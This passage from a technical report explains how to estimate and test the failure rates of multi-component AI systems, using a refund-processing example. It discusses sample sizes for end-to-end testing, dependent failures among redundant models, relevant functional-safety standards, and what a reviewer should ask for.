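The most direct check on any such estimate is to run the complete system and count its failures. If the failure rate is p, then n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can claim a rate below p with 95% confidence once that probability is 5% or less:

| Claim at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
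|---|---|---|
| Fails on less than 5% of requests | 59 | 93 |
| Fails on less than 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Fails on less than 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The company has to choose the number of runs in advance and draw the requests at random from the operating mix. Repeats of the same request don't count as additional draws. GPT-5-mini's 90 clean runs would support a failure rate below 3.3% if they were independent, but they covered only nine substances. Nine clean substances would support a rate below 28%, and only if someone had picked them at random.

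For the refund system, 500 requests are enough to choose between the two main estimates. The company should expect about 5 faulty orders if the true rate is 1.1% and about 24 if it is 4.9%. Finding 24 would give a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 7%. That would rule out the 1.1% estimate, which assumes full independence, but wouldn't distinguish 4.9% from 5.8%.

When failures are this common, the company should trust the end-to-end result over the calculation. The calculation still helps explain the result and predict the effect of a design change. If the two disagree by more than sampling error, the analyst has probably left out a failure event or misjudged how the components depend on one another.

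### Rare failures

End-to-end testing becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

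A system that answers separate requests is easier to test, because testers can run many requests at once. Butler and Finelli accept that their argument is weaker for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. For the refund company, the main obstacle would be scoring the results. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 orders without a failure, and checking them at two minutes each would take a clerk 10,000 hours.

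Combining component rates doesn't by itself reduce the testing needed to support a low failure rate for the whole system. Suppose the stages spoil 1% of orders and the reviewer misses 1% of those, so that 1 order in 10,000 goes out wrong. Testing the whole system to that level takes almost 30,000 clean runs, while supporting each 1% claim separately takes only 299 clean trials. But the reviewer's trials have to use faults that the stages really made, and the company would have to process about 30,000 orders to collect 299 of them. It can save work by planting faults instead, or by assuming that the reviewer's misses don't depend on what caused the fault, but these shortcuts made the refund system look several times safer than it was.

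Butler and Finelli make the same point about voting. If three programs each fail on one input in a million and their failures are independent, a majority vote fails on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

To narrow that range, testers would have to measure how often two programs fail on the same input. Any such shared failure defeats the vote, so the system fails at least as often as these coincidences occur. Showing that they are rare enough takes as much testing as measuring the system's reliability directly. A long test without coincidences can also mislead. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and coincident failures occur once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably contain no coincident failures.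 An analyst who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 in 10 billion per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

For very rare failures, combining component risks may be the only way to get an estimate, but nobody can check that estimate directly. Butler and Finelli see two options, accepting a less demanding reliability target or giving up on proving reliability by experiment, and they like neither. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". An honest report would present such an estimate as conditional, for example "1 in 10,000 if the reviewer's miss rate on real faults is 1%", and give the evidence for the condition.

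### What safety standards ask about dependent failures

Established machinery standards use checklists and default values to account for common-cause failures. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies two of these standards to a robot's safety system. Under ISO 13849-1, the redundant parts must score at least 65 points for measures against common-cause failure. For a cross-check under IEC 62061, the study assumes a common-cause fraction of 10%, which it calls conservative. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that copies of one model can share most of their failures, so an analyst shouldn't apply the 10% to them, though that figure may be reasonable for electrical switches.

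The general guidance for AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It recommends combining redundancy with diversity, for example by using different teams, training data, labelling rules and hardware. Under this guidance, developers who rely on redundancy in a safety argument should "demonstrate through simulation the absence of common cause failures between redundant networks". No finite simulation can show absence, so a reviewer should ask how many requests the simulation covered and what joint failure rate it rules out. The guidance also suggests that independently trained models are unlikely to fail on the same test cases, but the evidence on language models contradicts this.

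It is more careful about statistics. It explains that testers can put a confidence limit on the error rate for a given mix of inputs only if the test data resemble the data in service. It also suggests testing rare, high-impact events more often than they occur in service, which is sensible if the analyst weights the results back to the operating mix before reporting a failure rate.

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a system that detects stop signs. Developers must report the parts of the input space where the AI system falls short, analyse whether its outputs meet the safety requirements, and argue that their architectural and development measures are effective. For hardware faults and conventional systematic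 faults, they must follow the older car-safety standard, ISO 26262. These duties give a reviewer grounds to ask for joint test data, although they do not specifically require a measured joint failure rate.

ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that someone has already divided the vehicle's risk target into requirements for each component, which is the hardest step for a system with many parts. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects to this assumption.

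ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440, a series with the same title as TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 is subtitled "Requirements", so it may turn some of the current guidance into firmer rules. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

### What a reviewer should demand

Someone who has to approve an estimate can ask for the following, shown here with the answers the refund company might give:

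| Item | Example of an adequate answer |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | An order goes out with at least one wrong field |
| Operating mix | Shares of messages with and without an order number, from a dated log |
| Structure | A diagram that includes the vote counter, the hand-offs, the clerk and what happens when a component doesn't respond |
| Joint test data | Results for every component on the same requests, and a separate test of the whole system |
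| Dependence assumption | Half of stage A's failures defeat all three copies, with the counts behind that figure |
| Sensitivity range | 1.1% to 9.3%, depending mostly on the reviewer's miss rate |
| Versions | Dated versions of every model, prompt, tool and policy text |
| Triggers | A list of changes that make the estimate invalid, and the person who must redo it |

The reviewer should also use the tiers described in the previous section to check whether the evidence supports a guarantee or only an estimate. Even a careful analysis can easily miss an item, as the chemical-hazard study shows. Its failure network left out the fallback for a missing answer, and the researchers called two of the models by general names instead of dated versions, so the provider could change either model without anyone editing the system.

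How much work an update requires depends on which component changed. A new reviewer model doesn't change the stages' failure rates, but the company has to remeasure how often the reviewer misses real faults. A new model for stage A requires much more work because it changes the records that stage B receives and the kinds of fault that reach the reviewer. The old rates for stage B and the reviewer may then be wrong, even though neither component has changed. New prompts, new tools and a different mix of customers can have similar effects.

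Tunctürk and colleagues suggest rerunning the assessment after every such change and releasing the new version only if it passes. A fixed set of 500 requests would usually reveal a rise in the refund system's failure rate from 4.9% to 10%, because the expected number of faulty orders would go from about 24 to about 50. If the rate instead doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number would go only from 0.5 to 1. The end-to-end test couldn't detect that change, so the company would have to retest the components and their joint failures.
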